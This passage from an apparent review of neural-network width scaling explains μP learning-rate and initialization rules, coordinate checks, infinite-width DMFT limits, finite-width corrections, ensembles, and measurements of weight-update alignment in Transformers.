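where x₁ is the current activation vector and W₂⁽⁰⁾ the initial weight matrix. The effective update, ΔW₂ x₁, comes from the layer's own changed weights acting on the current activations. The propagating update, W₂⁽⁰⁾ Δx₁, comes from the initial weights acting on activations that earlier layers have changed. A layer whose own learning has vanished can therefore still have a changing output.

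μP makes both parts Θ(1) wherever they occur. The input layer has only an effective update, because training does not change the data.

The required sizes depend on how fast each sum grows with width. In an effective update, the weight changes align with the activations, so a sum over n neurons grows like n. In the propagating update of a hidden layer, the sum grows only like √n, even though gradients pass backward through W₂ and make Δx₁ depend on it. *Tensor Programs V* explains that a random n × n matrix with entries of size 1/√n lengthens any vector by at most a constant factor, so the typical entries of its output cannot be much larger than those of its input.

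The readout differs because it maps n activations to a fixed number of logits. The gradient for each activation in x₂ is proportional to its readout weight, so training pushes x₂ in the direction that most affects the logits. The products of initial readout weights and activation changes then mostly share a sign, and their sum grows like n. Researchers dispute whether this alignment persists in long training runs, and the case for μP's small initial readout weights depends on it.

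### Deriving μP layer by layer

In a hidden layer, sums involving the initial weights grow like √n, so these weights keep the variance of 1/n that they have in SP. Sums involving the updates grow like n, so the updates must have size 1/n.

In the readout, the initial weights and the updates both enter sums that grow like n, so both must have size 1/n. The initial weights therefore have variance 1/n², and at n = 10,000 they are 100 times smaller than in SP. In the input layer, each sum has a number of terms that does not depend on n, so the initial weights and the updates both have size 1.

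An Adam step is roughly as large as the learning rate, so the input layer's learning rate must not change with the width n, and those of the hidden and readout layers must be proportional to 1/n.

An SGD step is the learning rate times the gradient, so each layer's learning rate also depends on the size of its gradient. The gradient for a readout weight, an activation times the derivative of the loss, is Θ(1), so a step of size 1/n needs a learning rate of 1/n. Gradients for the other layers pass back through readout weights of size 1/n, so they have size 1/n too. The hidden layers need steps of size 1/n, so their learning rate is constant. The input layer needs steps of size 1, so its learning rate must grow like n.

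| | Input-like | Hidden | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial variance | 1 | 1/n | 1/n² |
| Required size of updates | 1 | 1/n | 1/n |
| Size of gradients | 1/n | 1/n | 1 |
| SGD learning rate | n | 1 | 1/n |
| Adam learning rate | 1 | 1/n | 1/n |

These entries leave out constant factors, so an engineer can start from an SP model that works well at width 256 and apply only the ratios. At width 4,096, the Adam learning rate of the hidden layers is 16 times smaller, the variance of the readout weights is 256 times smaller, and the learning rate of the embeddings is unchanged.

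Adam's updates still align with the activations, even though Adam rescales every gradient separately. Under SGD, the update to the weight from neuron j to neuron i is proportional to xⱼgᵢ, where xⱼ is the incoming activation and gᵢ is the gradient at neuron i. Adam's first step depends on little more than the sign of this product. If the activations are the same at the next step, the sum over j contains the terms sign(xⱼ) xⱼ = |xⱼ|, which are never negative, so the sum still grows like n.

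In *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023), Yang and Littwin extended the classification to Adam and other adaptive optimizers. Adam adds a small constant, ε, to the gradient's size before dividing by it. The derivation of μP assumes that ε is negligible, but the gradients of the input and hidden layers shrink like 1/n as the width n grows, so ε has to shrink too.

Published versions of μP can look quite different from this table. Yang and Hu's original version uses multipliers of √n, 1 and 1/√n for the three types of layer, with the same constant SGD learning rate for all three. For Adam, Everett and colleagues pair those multipliers with learning rates of 1/√n, 1/n and 1/√n. All these versions give the same training in the limit. A multiplier m scales a layer's learning speed by m² under SGD but only by m under Adam, where gradient size does not matter.

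#### A network small enough to check by hand

*Tensor Programs V* illustrates the difference between SP and μP with a linear network that has one hidden layer and a single number as its input. Let u be its list of n input weights and v its list of n readout weights. For an input of 1, the output is v · u. An SGD step with learning rate 1 adds θu to v and θv to u, where θ depends on the error, and the new output is

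v · u + θ(u · u + v · v) + θ² u · v.

In SP with n = 10,000, the entries of u have size 1 and those of v have size 0.01, so u · u is about 10,000 and v · v about 1. With θ = 0.5, one step changes the output by about 5,000.

In μP, the entries of v have size 0.0001. The learning rate is n times larger for u and n times smaller for v, so the term in θ becomes θ(u · u/n + n v · v) = θ(1 + 1). With θ = 0.5, the output changes by 1. Each hidden activation changes by θnvⱼ, which is typically 0.5, or half its initial size. The exact equations that Yang and Hu derive for this network at infinite width give the same result. Solving them requires tracking only four numbers, however many steps training takes.

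#### Why every layer matters

Some other parameterizations also learn features, but μP is the only stable one in Yang and Hu's class that updates every layer as much as possible. For example, dividing SP's logits by √n and using a constant SGD learning rate lets the hidden layers learn features, but the input layer's preactivations change only by about 1/n, so in the limit that layer behaves as if its weights were fixed.

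In *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (2023), Yang, Simon and Bernstein characterize μP by how much matrices stretch vectors. The weights and their updates should each be able to change the size of a vector's typical entry by a factor that does not depend on width. They prove that, within the class, μP is the only stable parameterization with this property. Their result covers convolutional networks, Transformers and adaptive optimizers, but Haas and colleagues cite work in which the condition does not give the correct scaling for Mamba, a state-space model.

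Transformers may also need a different scaling in their attention layers. An attention layer takes the dot product of a query and a key, both vectors of length d, and normally divides it by √d. This suits random vectors, but training correlates queries with keys, so their dot product grows like d. *Tensor Programs V* therefore divides by d. The change matters only if widening the model makes each attention head larger, not if it adds more heads of the same size.

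### What the counting predicts for standard training

The same counting applies to SP with SGD, where all weights share one learning rate proportional to n^s. The readout weights have size 1/√n, and so do the gradients that pass back through them.

- In a hidden layer, each weight changes by n^s × n^(−1/2), and a sum of n aligned terms turns this into an effective update of n^(s + 1/2).
- In the readout, the gradient is Θ(1), so each weight changes by n^s and the logits change by n^(s + 1). The changed hidden activations add a propagating update that also grows like n^(s + 1).
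- In the input layer, there is no sum over n terms, so the effective update is n^(s − 1/2).

If s is greater than −1, the logits diverge as the network gets wider. If s = −1, the logit change stays constant, but the hidden activations change only by 1/√n, so feature learning vanishes. Keeping hidden-layer updates constant requires s = −1/2, but then the logit change grows like √n.

Suppose a network's width grows from 256 to 4,096 and its learning rate scales as width to the power −1, falling from 0.016 to 0.001. The hidden-layer gradients are 4 times smaller and the learning rate is 16 times smaller, so each hidden weight moves 64 times less. Each hidden unit sums over 16 times as many inputs, so the effective update is 4 times smaller. In the readout, the gradients stay the same size, so each weight moves 16 times less. Each logit sums over 16 times as many terms, so the change in the logits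 stays constant.

The same calculation for other exponents gives the following changes after one step, as the width grows from 256 to 4,096:

| Learning rate exponent | Learning rate | Input-layer update | Hidden-layer update | Logit change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16 times smaller | 64 times smaller | 4 times smaller | constant |
| −1/2 | 4 times smaller | 16 times smaller | constant | 4 times larger |
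| 0 | constant | 4 times smaller | 4 times larger | 16 times larger |

No single learning rate suits all the layers. Everett and colleagues write that either the readout explodes or the hidden layers stop learning, and warn that the problem may go unnoticed in small models. When the learning rate scales as 1/width, making the network 16 times wider still leaves hidden-layer updates at a quarter of their original size. Yang and Hu therefore stress that their result does not contradict the feature learning observed in finite SP networks.

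According to Yang and Hu's theory, giving each layer its own learning rate cannot fix SP. If the hidden activations change by Θ(1), the initial readout weights of size 1/√n turn that into a logit change of order √n. Everett and colleagues weaken the alignment assumption behind this step. Under the weaker assumption, SP can learn features stably if each layer has the right learning rate.

Yang and Hu tested their prediction for the largest stable learning rate by training MLPs with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10. In SP this rate fell in proportion to 1/n, as predicted, and in μP it stayed constant. They used squared loss, and by their definition training is unstable if the logits grow with width at all, even if that growth does no harm. Their experiment therefore does not show what happens under cross-entropy, which can remain small when the logits are very large.

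The prediction also changes with the optimizer. Under Adam, an exponent of −1 gives hidden layers updates of constant size, so they learn features. Haas and colleagues calculate that the input-like layers stop learning as the width grows, while the logits still diverge through the propagating update of the readout. An exponent of −1 measured in a Transformer trained with Adam is therefore not evidence that the network is in the kernel regime.

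### Checking the scaling in code

A mistake in one layer's learning rate can be hard to spot in a large program, so *Tensor Programs V* proposes a test called a coordinate check. The user trains the same model at several widths for a few steps and records how much a typical entry of each activation vector has changed since the start. If μP is implemented correctly, a plot of these changes against width on logarithmic axes should be flat. An upward slope means that the activations will blow up in wider models, and a downward slope means that they will stop changing during training.

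*Tensor Programs V* applied this check to a Transformer over four steps of Adam. In SP, the logits and attention scores changed more in wider models after one step, while the change in the word embeddings did not depend on width. Lowering the learning rate for all weights would control the logits but would also stop the embeddings from learning. In μP, all three changes were roughly the same at every width.

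This check measures the total change in a layer's output, so it can miss a layer that no longer learns. Haas and colleagues use a refined coordinate check, which measures effective and propagating updates separately. They applied it to a GPT-style Transformer in SP, trained with Adam and a learning rate proportional to 1/n. The effective updates from the last LayerNorm's own weights shrank as the model got wider. The layer still appeared to be learning normally because its output changed by about the same amount at every width, but that change came from the hidden layers before it.

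## How closely do finite networks follow the feature-learning limit?

μP networks of different widths may learn different things, because their activations could change by the same amount in different ways. Testing whether a finite μP network computes nearly the same function as an infinitely wide one requires knowing what the infinite network computes.

### Solving for the limit

*Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2022) derives equations for the limit using dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT), a method from statistical physics. DMFT describes a network by averages over its neurons instead of by its weights. For two inputs at two training times, a layer's feature kernel Φ is the product of a neuron's two activations, averaged over the layer's neurons. A gradient kernel is the same average for the gradients that reach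 the neurons. Together these kernels determine the tangent kernel, and so how the network's outputs change. At infinite width, none of these kernels depends on the random draw of starting weights.

Each neuron then follows its own random path, independently of the others in its layer. In a network with one hidden layer, its preactivation for input x at time t is

h(x, t) = u(x) + γ₀ ∫₀ᵗ Σᵢ Δᵢ(s) Φ(x, xᵢ) g(xᵢ, s) ds.

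u(x) is a Gaussian random number that comes from the starting weights, Δᵢ(s) is the error signal on training example i at time s, Φ(x, xᵢ) is the similarity of x and xᵢ, and g measures how strongly this neuron affects the output. Deeper networks need an additional term for correlations between forward and backward signals. The constant γ₀ sets the strength of feature learning. If γ₀ is 0, the integral disappears, the preactivation does not change during training, and the network is in the kernel regime. If γ₀ is 1, the equations match the limit that Yang and Hu derived for μP.

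In deep networks the equations are circular, because the kernels are averages over neurons whose paths depend on the kernels. Bordelon and Pehlevan start from a guess for the kernels, simulate a sample of neurons, recompute the kernels from that sample, and repeat until the kernels stop changing. With P training examples and T time steps, each kernel is a matrix with PT rows, and the computing time grows like (PT)³. For a thousand examples and a hundred steps, each kernel has 100,000 rows and 10 billion entries. This makes the method infeasible for a ResNet trained on millions of images.

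On small problems, the solutions agree well with real networks. Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, trained a two-layer network of width 5,000 on 300 images from two CIFAR-10 classes. They proposed that, with weight decay, the infinite network ends up performing kernel regression:

f(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + λκI)⁻¹ y.

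This resembles the formula for the frozen tangent kernel, but K is now the tangent kernel at the end of training, after it has adapted to the data. Here k(x) lists the kernel's values between x and the training examples, λ is the strength of the weight decay, and κ is a constant that depends on the architecture. The formula works because weight decay gradually erases the starting weights, so the final preactivations depend only on what the network has learned. The trained network's predictions matched the formula with weight decay but not without it.

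Lauditi and colleagues also found that adaptive kernels had lower test loss than fixed ones, except in a narrow range of small dataset sizes where feature learning overfitted. Adaptive kernels are harder to use than the original NTK, though, because finding one requires solving for the effects of training.

### The widest network as a stand-in

For larger tasks, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, used the widest network they could train in place of the infinite one. They trained image and language models in μP at many widths, mostly on data that the networks saw only once. They call a property consistent if its values settle into a small interval beyond some width. The width at which the loss curves nearly coincided depended strongly on the task:

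| Task | Network | Training | Width needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m (5 million small images) | ResNet-18 | one pass | 128 |
| ImageNet (about a million photographs) | ResNet-18 | four passes, with heavily altered copies of the images | about 512 |
| Wikitext-103 (Wikipedia articles) | four-block Transformer | one pass | about 4,000 |

For the ResNets, width means the number of channels per layer. All these widths are within the range used in practice; GPT-3, for example, has a width of 12,288.

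Networks can have the same loss and still make different mistakes, so Vyas and colleagues also compared individual predictions. For a fixed test image or masked word, the logit for the correct answer converged as width grew. Across a set of test examples, the typical distance between a network's logits and those of the widest network shrank steadily as width increased.

The hidden layers also behaved similarly across widths. Before training, the preactivations in a late ResNet layer followed a Gaussian distribution. After training they did not, but their new distribution was nearly the same at every large width. The feature-learning limit predicts this change, whereas in the kernel limit the distribution would have stayed Gaussian. In the Transformer, the preactivations stayed fairly close to Gaussian, but their mean and variance changed. Feature kernels also converged as width increased,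 as did attention matrices, which record how much each token draws on each other token.

This agreement extended to the effects of large learning rates. Large rates make training jumpy and can produce the "edge of stability", where the sharpness of the loss (its largest curvature in any direction) rises until training is barely stable and then hovers there. In μP, sharpness followed a similar course at every large width on CIFAR-5m. Early in training, even the bumps that individual batches caused in the loss curve lined up across widths.

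Ma, Dayan and colleagues provide less direct evidence in *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026). They trained a network to predict properties of other trained networks from their weights, using only narrow networks as examples, and then applied it to wider ones. It still worked well on μP networks up to 42 times the width of its training examples, but did worse on networks with standard parameterization. This is only possible if training leaves similar patterns in narrow and wide weights. But they also designed the predictor to ignore many differences between widths, so its success does not show that the networks compute nearly the same function.

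How closely finite networks follow their infinite-width limit depends on the parameterization. Vyas and colleagues trained four-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 in μP and in the NTK parameterization, set up to behave identically at width 128. In the NTK parameterization, wider networks learned more slowly and performed worse because feature learning weakened with width. The μP networks approached their limit faster as width grew. Lauditi and colleagues found a similar contrast using gradient descent with added noise. The test losses of their NTK-type networks varied with width and differed from the limit, while those of their μP networks matched the theoretical curves.

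Vyas and colleagues found that networks in standard parameterization had different loss curves at different widths, and that some widths failed to train. However, they used the same learning rate at every width, whereas practitioners would retune it, so their comparison does not show how similar well-tuned networks are.

#### What the stand-in costs

Treating the widest network as infinite assumes that it is close to the limit. If it is not, the measured distances understate the true error. Suppose the error falls smoothly as n^(−1/2), where n is the width. A network a quarter as wide as the widest one has twice the error, so the gap between the two is half of the narrower network's true error. If the error falls as n^(−0.2), the gap is about a quarter of the narrower network's true error.

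Vyas and colleagues also compared each width with the next one up, and these differences shrank as well. But shrinking differences do not prove convergence, because a sequence whose successive differences are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on grows without bound. Yang and Hu's theorems guarantee that a limit exists for a fixed number of training steps, but do not establish how wide a ResNet or Transformer must be to come near it.

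### When narrow networks fall behind

On ImageNet and in language modelling, networks of different widths had almost the same loss early in training, but their losses later separated. The narrowest networks left the common curve first and ended with a higher loss. GPT-2-style models trained on 2.5 billion tokens of web text followed the same pattern. Wider networks therefore follow the infinite-width limit for more of training.

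This makes it less reassuring that a width of 4,000 was sufficient. That figure applies to a small Transformer that read about 100 million words once, whereas today's large language models train on trillions. The limit may describe the early part of such a run very well and still predict the final loss poorly, which is what most people want to predict. Vyas and colleagues caution that their evidence covers growing width with training time held fixed, not limits in which both grow together.

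Part of the deviation is random, because narrow networks with different starting weights learn somewhat different functions. The variance between them falls like 1/n as the width n grows, and averaging the logits of many such networks removes it. Vyas and colleagues call the remaining gap between the average and the infinite network the bias of narrower width. For instance, if three narrow networks output 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 where the infinite network would output 0.9, their average is 0.7, which leaves an error of 0.2.

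In single-pass training, the bias of narrow networks (their systematic difference from the infinite network) was much larger than their variance, and it was larger on harder tasks. A large ensemble of narrow networks therefore still performed worse than one wide network.

Vyas and colleagues traced the bias to the tangent kernel. They averaged the kernels of many networks at each width and found that the eigenvectors changed with width, while the eigenvalues hardly did. In narrower networks, more of the target function lay along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues, and the network learns those parts of the function slowly.

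A wide and a narrow network with the same eigenvalues can have different losses during training if the target is split differently between their eigenvectors. Suppose each network has two eigenvectors, with eigenvalues 1 and 0.1, and the slow one accounts for 10 percent of the squared target in the wide network but 20 percent in the narrow one. By time 3, the fast component has lost almost all of its squared error, while the slow component still has 55 percent. The remaining loss is about 6 percent of the original in the wide network and 11 percent in the narrow one.

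The clearest evidence for this explanation comes from small networks trained in the kernel regime to fit a quadratic polynomial. The final kernels of the CIFAR-5m ResNets showed the same pattern, but these kernels had changed during training, so they can explain only part of the result.

### Corrections for finite width

DMFT also predicts how a wide but finite network deviates from the limit. In *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023) start from the probability that random initial weights produce a given set of kernels and predictions, q. This probability is proportional to e^(nS(q)), where n is the width and S does not depend on n. As n grows, the probability concentrates around the q that maximizes S, which is the infinite-width solution.

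Near its maximum, S is approximately a downward parabola, so q is approximately Gaussian with a variance proportional to 1/n. Kernels and predictions therefore typically fluctuate by about 1/√n, and their averages shift by about 1/n. At width 10,000, ignoring constant factors, the fluctuation is 0.01 and the shift is 0.0001. Under squared loss, the variance of the predictions adds to the expected loss, so both effects change the loss by an amount of order 1/n.

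Bordelon and Pehlevan checked these predictions on 1,000 two-layer networks of width 256, each trained on a single example. The predicted variances closely matched the measured ones. The networks' outputs on the training example first spread apart and then converged as every network fitted it, but their outputs on a test input still differed. Stronger feature learning reduced these remaining differences, so networks that learn features strongly can be closer to their infinite-width limit than lazier networks are to theirs.

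The corrections grow with the amount of data. In a two-layer linear network trained on P unrelated examples, the shift in the average still contributes an error of order 1/n, but the variance contributes an error of order P/n because each example adds its own random error. For n = 1,000, P/n is 0.01 with 10 examples and 1 with 1,000 examples, where the corrections are no longer small and the approximation fails. If each example appears only once in training, the input dimension replaces P in this ratio. The corrections also grow with depth, since random variation in the kernels accumulates from layer to layer.

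Surprisingly, the oscillations at the edge of stability did not magnify small differences between networks in a two-layer model, where the variance between networks fell even after the oscillations began. This fits the close agreement in sharpness that Vyas and colleagues saw on CIFAR-5m.

The theory was less complete on a realistic task. Bordelon and Pehlevan trained six-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, eight at each width. Wider networks learned faster even after averaging over the eight, so the difference was due to bias, not variance. As predicted, the effect of width n on learning speed was proportional to 1/n, until the width fell to around 100 and a 1/n² term became noticeable. The derivation is rigorous by the standards of theoretical physics but is not a formal proof. Computing all the corrections for a deep network would also require a matrix with about T⁴P⁴ entries, where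 T is the number of training steps and P the number of training examples, so for large models the theory mostly predicts exponents, not coefficients.

### Repeated data

Training on the same data many times weakens the agreement between widths. Vyas and colleagues trained networks for many passes on 200,000 images from CIFAR-5m. The test losses converged across widths, but the training losses did not, even at the largest widths. The training losses were close to zero, so their differences were large only in relative terms. When half the labels in a set of 50,000 images were made noisy, the networks overfitted and test performance varied strongly with width. Some ensembles of narrow networks beat ensembles of wider ones, contradicting the usual finding that wider is better.

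Language models show a similar reversal. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, trained Transformers repeatedly on fixed samples of web text. The loss on new text fell for roughly 9 to 14 passes and then rose. At the same training budget, four averaged models reached a loss 0.16 nats per token lower than one model of twice the width. (A nat is the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms.)

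Their explanation separates the errors that all members of an ensemble share from those that differ between members. For E members and squared loss, the expected loss is

L = C_shared + (C_single − C_shared)/E,

where C_single is one member's expected squared error and C_shared is the average product of two members' errors. Yang and colleagues solved a simple model in which the features are random and fixed. When the number of trainable weights equals the number of examples, C_shared stays bounded while the difference keeps growing with training time. Averaging suppresses exactly the part that grows. Because the features are fixed, this model can explain overfitting but not the bias that comes from narrow networks learning worse features.

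*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) extrapolated to unlimited size with fixed data. It estimated that the loss approaches a significantly lower limit when members are added to an ensemble than when parameters are added to a single regularized model. When data are scarce, an infinitely large single model may therefore not be the best target.

Width can also hurt when the data change over time. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) compared finite MLPs with a simulation of the infinite-width limit on a sequence of tasks. With weak feature learning, wider networks forgot less of the earlier tasks, as the kernel picture suggests, but beyond a certain strength of feature learning they forgot more. In both cases, forgetting approached its infinite-width value as width increased.

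### How fast the loss falls with width

The finite-width corrections suggest a simple law: at a fixed point in training, the gap between a network's loss and the infinite-width loss should shrink like 1/n. Vyas and colleagues tested this by fitting

loss = C n^(−β) + D

to their results after two passes through ImageNet and one through Wikitext-103. D is the estimated loss at infinite width. The formula fitted very well, which supports the assumption that the networks were approaching a limit, although a formula with three adjustable constants can fit a limited set of widths quite easily. The exponent β depended on the task and was far from 1 in both cases. The 1/n law therefore fails late in training on hard tasks, and Vyas and colleagues conclude that describing this stage needs a new theory.

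*Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) describes two scaling regimes that Bahri and colleagues had distinguished earlier. If a network is wide enough that random fluctuations around the limit account for its excess loss, the exponent is 1 whatever the data. In the other regime, the loss depends on how finely the model can resolve the data, and the exponent for the amount of training data is at least 4/d, where d is the number of dimensions in which the data really vary. If the exponent is exactly 4/d, doubling the training data removes 29 percent of the excess loss for d = 8 but only 7 percent for d = 40.

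The chemistry models in that work had an exponent of about 1 in model size, which the work interprets as a sign that the networks are wide enough to behave like linear models with random features. The exponent alone cannot establish this, because the leading correction to the feature-learning limit is also proportional to 1/n. Other mechanisms give similar values. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) measured an exponent of 1.3 in a toy model that compresses many features into a vector of 32 to 512 numbers. For real models, *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reports that the part of the loss due to width follows a power law, but this alone does not identify the mechanism.

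The largest test of the variance prediction covers public language models. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) measured disagreement as the drop in loss from averaging the log-probabilities of similar models, many of which differed only in their random seed. Disagreement fell as a power of the parameter count, with an exponent between −0.08 and −0.20 depending on the model family. In one family trained with different seeds on the C4 web-text dataset, ten times as many parameters reduced disagreement by about 31 percent.

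A variance proportional to 1/n would fall faster. A Transformer's parameter count grows roughly like n² if only the width grows, so ten times as many parameters would mean 3.2 times the width and 68 percent less variance. If depth grew in proportion to width, the reduction would still be 54 percent. This comparison suggests that one cannot apply the 1/n law to differences between language models of different sizes, although it is not a clean test of the theory, which holds depth and training time fixed and assumes a parameterization such as μP.

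In the same C4 family, the error that averaging could not remove fell by about 42 percent with ten times as many parameters, faster than the disagreement did. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that ensembles become more competitive with single larger models as models grow. The remaining error includes mistakes that an infinitely wide network trained on the same data would also make, so it is not the same as the bias of narrower width. Unlike the measured disagreement, the estimate of this error also depends on an assumed value for the loss that no model could avoid.

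## Do weight updates line up with activations as the theory assumes?

The exponents derived so far depend on how well weights align with the activations they multiply. If alignment fades during a long run, the predicted exponents are wrong for most of training, and larger learning rates would be safe.

### What the theory assumes

Training changes a layer's output through the effective update, ΔW x, and the propagating update, W₀ Δx. Each entry of these matrix-vector products is a sum of n terms, and its size grows like n^p times the typical size of a matrix entry times that of a vector entry. The alignment exponent p is 1/2 if the terms have random signs and 1 if they mostly share a sign. The derivation of μP assumed p = 1 for effective updates in both hidden and readout layers. It assumed p = 1/2 for propagating updates in hidden layers and p = 1 for those in the readout.

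Everett and colleagues treat these exponents as unknowns. They recover Yang and Hu's stability conditions exactly when the exponents take the values above. They then assume 1/2 for all propagating updates, including the readout's, and compare two cases for the effective updates: "full alignment" (exponent 1) and "no alignment" (exponent 1/2). In standard parameterization, the largest stable learning rates then have these exponents:

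| | Full alignment | No alignment |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, hidden layers | −1/2 | 0 |
| SGD, readout | −1 | −1/2 |
| Adam, hidden layers and readout | −1 | −1/2 |

Full alignment always makes the change in a sum over n inputs larger by a factor of √n. Under Adam with learning rate η, for example, a step changes the sum by about nη with full alignment and about √n η without it.

This factor matches the gap between the theoretical exponent of −1 for ordinary training and the value near −1/2 common in practice. Under Adam, a loss of alignment could explain the whole gap, because an exponent of −1/2 would then keep both the hidden updates and the logits constant in size. Under SGD with one learning rate for all layers, it would explain only why training is stable. The hidden layers' effective updates would still shrink like 1/√n, so wide networks would stop learning features.

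### Alignment in 50,000-step runs

The largest study of this question is by Everett and colleagues, who trained tens of thousands of language models with up to 26.8 billion parameters, at fourteen widths. They compared three optimizers (SGD, Adam, and Adam with parameter scaling, which multiplies each update by the current size of the weights) and four parameterizations (standard, NTK, μP and mean-field). Every model trained on C4 web text for 50,000 steps, in batches of 256 sequences of 512 tokens, without weight decay. The learning rate rose from zero over the first 1,000 steps (warmup) and then fell back to zero.

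At three model sizes they tracked a log alignment ratio,

A = logₙ [ size(Wx) / (size(W) × size(x)) ],

where W is the layer's current weight matrix, x its current input and n the number of inputs. Size means the root mean square of the entries. At width 4,096, a typical initial weight in a hidden layer is 1/64. If the entries of x have size 1 and the output also has size 1, the ratio in brackets is 64 and A is 0.5. If every product in the sum shared a sign, the output would have size 64 and A would be 1. An A of 0.75 corresponds to an output of size 8.

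Every layer's alignment ratio started at 0.5, as expected with random weights. Under Adam at width 4,096, the readout's ratio then rose above 0.9 in μP and mean-field parameterization, but peaked between 0.7 and 0.8 in the other two. The MLP layers' ratios never exceeded 0.8. The high values were brief, and in μP the readout's ratio was much lower for the vast majority of steps. Everett and colleagues suggest that μP's readout updates soon outweigh its small initial weights, so the ratio at first reflects a few well-aligned updates, then falls because the sum of many updates aligns less well. Under SGD, the measurements were too unstable to interpret with confidence.

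They conclude that the usual assumptions may be too conservative, but they do not derive learning rates from the measurements. Alignment varies over time and between layers of the same kind, and depends on the learning rate. In their learning rate sweeps with Adam, the full-alignment exponents still fit the best learning rates more closely than the no-alignment exponents did.

An intermediate ratio is also hard to interpret as an exponent. If the output were 8 times as large as random signs would make it at every width, the true exponent would be 1/2, but A would be 0.75 at width 4,096 and 0.71 at width 16,384. Everett and colleagues found that A was similar across their three model sizes and took this as a sign of large-width behaviour, but a decline this slow would be easy to miss because A keeps changing during training.

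### Measuring the updates separately

Haas and colleagues object that the ratio mixes the initial weights with the updates. Suppose a hidden layer of width 10,000 in μP has initial weights of size 0.01 and updates of size 0.0001. If the updates align perfectly with the activations, they contribute about 1 to the output, as much as the initial weights do. If the two contributions are unrelated, the total is about 1.4. But the initial weights still account for nearly all of the size of W, so the log alignment ratio is about 0.54, close to what it would be if the updates were unaligned.

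Everett and colleagues chose the combined alignment because the separate contributions can reinforce or cancel each other, and only the combined alignment determines the size of the activations. But the learning rate directly controls only the updates, so the alignment of the updates is the relevant one for choosing the learning rate.

Haas and colleagues also measured alignment using the operator norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch any vector, instead of the size of a typical matrix entry. Their measure divides the factor by which the matrix stretches the activation vector by this maximum. If the theory is right, this ratio should not shrink as width grows. It would scale as width^(−1/2) if effective updates lost their alignment completely.

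Haas and colleagues measured alignment in GPT-style Transformers in SP, trained with AdamW (Adam with weight decay) at widths from 256 to 4,096. In the last LayerNorm, an MLP layer and the readout, they measured how well the total weight change since the start of training aligned with the current activations, and how well the initial weights aligned with the change in activations. Alignment tended to fall during training, but by a similar amount at every width. After about 2,000 batches, the exponents relating alignment to width were much closer to 0 than to −0.5. They conclude that lost alignment cannot explain the large learning rates of ordinary training, which they attribute to the loss function instead.

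Their evidence is weaker for the readout's initial weights, whose alignment is the assumption that Everett and colleagues dropped. In a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 and a width of 4,096, the initial readout is a random matrix with far more rows than columns, which stretches all vectors by similar factors. By standard estimates for random matrices, the smallest factor is about 0.55 times the largest. The operator-norm measure would therefore stay between about 0.55 and 1, whether or not training had aligned the activations with the readout weights. Haas and colleagues note that when the width is much smaller than the vocabulary, standard initial readout weights may not make the logits grow.

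### Relative updates and large batches

Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) find in *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* that μP's alignment assumptions hold only briefly. They trained 20-block LLaMA-style Transformers at widths from 128 to 2,048, for 20,000 steps of about a million tokens each. They used standard initial weights with μP's learning rates, as Everett and colleagues had recommended.

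Their analysis concerns relative updates, meaning the size of an update divided by the size of the current weights. If all the weights in a layer double and a normalization step rescales the output, the network computes the same function, but an update of fixed size now has half the effect. For a layer with inputs X and outputs Y = WX, a single update ΔW changes the outputs by ΔY = ΔW X, and

‖ΔY‖/‖Y‖ = (α_ΔW / α_W) × ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖.

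The update alignment α_ΔW is ‖ΔW X‖/(‖ΔW‖ ‖X‖), where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. The weight alignment α_W is the same ratio for W. Both lie between 0 and 1, and random weights have an alignment of about 1/√n.

μP assumes that α_ΔW does not depend on width and that α_W stays near 1/√n. Their quotient, the alignment ratio, then grows like √n, so relative updates must shrink like 1/√n to keep the relative change in the outputs constant. From width 128 to 2,048, that is a 4-fold reduction. Adam's learning rate has to fall 16-fold to achieve it, because the initial weights are themselves 4 times smaller.

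In the LLaMA runs, the alignment ratio depended on width at the start of training but quickly fell to about 1 at both the narrowest and widest settings. Halfway through training it was near 1 in every layer, whereas μP's assumptions imply about 45 for most layers at width 2,048. If the ratio is 1 at all widths, relative updates should be the same size at all widths, and μP makes wide networks learn too slowly by shrinking those updates as width grows.

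#### Why large batches weaken alignment

Kosson and colleagues trace the change in update alignment to batch size. For one neuron trained with SGD, each example's gradient is a multiple of that example's activation vector, so with one example per batch, the update aligns perfectly with the example. In a batch of B unrelated examples, the neuron's output on any one of them also changes because of the other B − 1. Each of these contributions is weaker by a factor of about √n, where n is the width, but their random sum grows like √B. In a Transformer, every token acts as an example. With a million tokens and a width of 2,048, the other tokens' combined contribution is about 23 times as large as the token's own. The update is then almost unrelated to any single token, with an alignment of only about 1/√n.

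Real gradients have something in common, which the signal-to-noise ratio φ measures. It is the squared size of the average gradient divided by the average squared deviation of individual gradients from it. In a simple probabilistic model, Kosson and colleagues find

α_ΔW ≈ √(1/n + 1/B + φ/(1 + φ)).

Early in training, gradients point in similar directions and φ is large. If φ = 0.1, the alignment is 0.31 at width 128 and 0.30 at width 2,048, so it barely changes with width, much as μP assumes. If φ later falls to 0.0001, the alignment is 0.089 at width 128 and 0.024 at width 2,048, nearly the 4-fold difference expected of random vectors.

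The formula also shows how the infinite-width theory can be correct in the limit but not apply at a given finite width. For any fixed φ above zero, 1/n becomes negligible as the width n grows, and the alignment stops depending on width. With φ = 0.0001, this happens only at widths well above 10,000.

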